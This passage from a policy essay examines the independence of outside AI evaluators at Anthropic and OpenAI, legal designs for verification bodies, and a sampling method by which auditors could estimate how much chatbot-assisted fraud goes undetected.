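Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter calls for outside assessors to have the same access as internal assessors, direct access to the company's board, freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation.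 It also calls for each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

In private, the companies asked for much more control than their promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both had sought significant control over what assessors could publish. The companies feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

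*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies were still insisting on strict control on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic told Reuters that established partners already decided what to publish, and that it kept a right to approve reports only from firms new to the work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said evaluators could disclose when it had made large cuts.

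The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR now works inside both companies and a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But the facts that a developer most wants to hide can be the ones that show how dangerous a model is, and the dispute is then over who decides what to withhold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, shows how this works in practice. The evaluators stated their broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR was able to disclose the cuts and include a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed. METR's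 notice also describes a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the limited categories in Anthropic's announcement.

OpenAI's terms also limit what the assessors can publish. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Transluce can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which meets one of the letter's demands, but the public won't see them in full.

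Trade secrets would be a weaker objection to publishing misuse figures. Knowing how many frauds a classifier missed last month does not help a competitor train a better model. The number might embarrass the company. Details of how the fraudsters avoided detection could help other fraudsters, but an assessor can publish the number without those details.

### Whether the assessors are independent

Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they examine or depending on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR would fail the stricter tests that apply to accountants. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any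 authority it has.

The last point matters most. Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Despite its social ties, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, though outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been harsher without those ties.

Goodfire's position is more awkward. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the programme looks much like contract work for OpenAI, which may be useful but is not an audit.

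### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on September 29, 2026, also covers companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. On December 3 the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

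Neither these deadlines nor Anthropic's description of the pledge mentions usage or misuse data. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts that, a company can comply without showing an auditor any user conversations or records of bans. The January standards could change this, because a system for detecting and recording misuse is an internal control in the ordinary sense of the term. An auditor could then at least check whether the company counts its cases consistently and follows its own rules for referring users to the police.

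### Verification bodies with legal rights

A stronger design would give independent bodies a legal right to operational logs and incident records, so that access no longer depended on the developer's consent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines a verification organisation as a licensed, expert body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. It recommends that such bodies examine both the most advanced models and how companies use AI in particular settings. The same model might screen job applicants at one firm and draft emails at another, and perhaps only the first use needs an independent check. Because systems change, verification should also continue after release and draw on records of incidents and real use.

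American states have begun to legislate, but mostly for other purposes. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risks. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will designate qualified verification organisations, but developers do not have to use them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require licensed bodies to assess large developers every six months, also for catastrophic risks. Auditors looking for catastrophic risks would have little reason to measure how many people are defrauded with a chatbot's help.

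An auditor could answer such questions only if the law let it draw its own samples from the logs, see the list of flagged cases and what the company did about each, and publish totals without the company's approval. To keep inspections of the company from becoming searches of its customers, the law would also have to forbid the auditor from passing individual users' conversations to the police or anyone else except in narrowly defined emergencies.

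The work would be expensive. For its pilot review of the chemical and biological sections of one Anthropic report, SecureBio received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 further questions over two months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation and related work. Large developers could afford regular audits, but small ones might not be able to, so the duty should probably apply only to developers with more than a certain number of users.

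Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates. For example, developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which a public authority would use to pay the auditors it assigns. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic also favours a pooled fund or government money in the long run, and plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

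A levy does not prevent capture, in which the companies under inspection gradually come to control the inspectors. Few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or might like to. Kalkar and colleagues think capture is already a danger, because embedding assessors in a company gets everyone used to evaluation on the company's terms. Auditors who spend years at one company may also adopt its view of which problems matter. Rotating auditors and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have audited would help. The industry could still influence the authority that licenses auditors, and politicians could press that authority to look for whichever harms suit their own interests.

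### How an audit could count missed misuse

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a month, and the company's staff confirm 5,000 cases of attempted fraud among those its classifiers flag. To estimate how many other cases the classifiers missed, an auditor draws a random sample from the unflagged conversations.

If one in 10,000 of those conversations involves fraud, there are about 10,000 missed cases. To estimate that share to within a margin *r* (0.2 for 20% either way) at the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor needs a sample of about

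*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*r*² × *p*),

where *p* is the share of conversations with the harm, here 0.0001.

| What the auditor wants | Conversations needed | Cases expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one case | 30,000 | 3 |
| An estimate to within 50% | 154,000 | 15 |
| An estimate to within 20% | 960,000 | 96 |
| An estimate to within 10% | 3.84 million | 384 |

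The first row also implies that if the auditor checks 30,000 conversations and finds no fraud, the true rate is probably below one in 10,000. The company could still be missing up to 10,000 cases a month, so it should not advertise the result as proof that it misses nothing.

With 960,000 conversations, the auditor would typically estimate between 8,000 and 12,000 missed cases. Since the company caught 5,000, its detection rate would be about a third (between 29% and 38%). None of the developers' published misuse reports contains a detection rate. Repeating the audit every six months would also show whether a rise in bans came from more fraud or better detection.

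Reading all 960,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person about 18 years. A model could screen them first for about $470, at the price Anthropic reported for Clio in 2024. If the model caught 90% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, the auditor's staff would have to read about 9,700 conversations, which would take about 320 hours. They would confirm about 86 cases, then divide by 0.9 to account for those the model missed and estimate a total of 96.

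The auditor has to know that 90% figure, and could measure it by mixing known examples of fraud into the sample. The auditor should also use a different model from the developer's, because the same model would tend to overlook the same cases. It should count accounts as well as conversations, because one fraudster could be responsible for half the cases in the sample, which would make the margins in the table too narrow.

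Some frauds, like the dating-app studio's, can't be detected from any single conversation. To find them, the auditor would have to sample accounts and examine all of each account's activity over several weeks, which intrudes more on the many innocent people in the sample than reading single conversations would.

The auditor could not sample traffic afterwards from customers with zero data retention. It would have to run its screening model on that traffic in real time, and could not go back to read a doubtful case.
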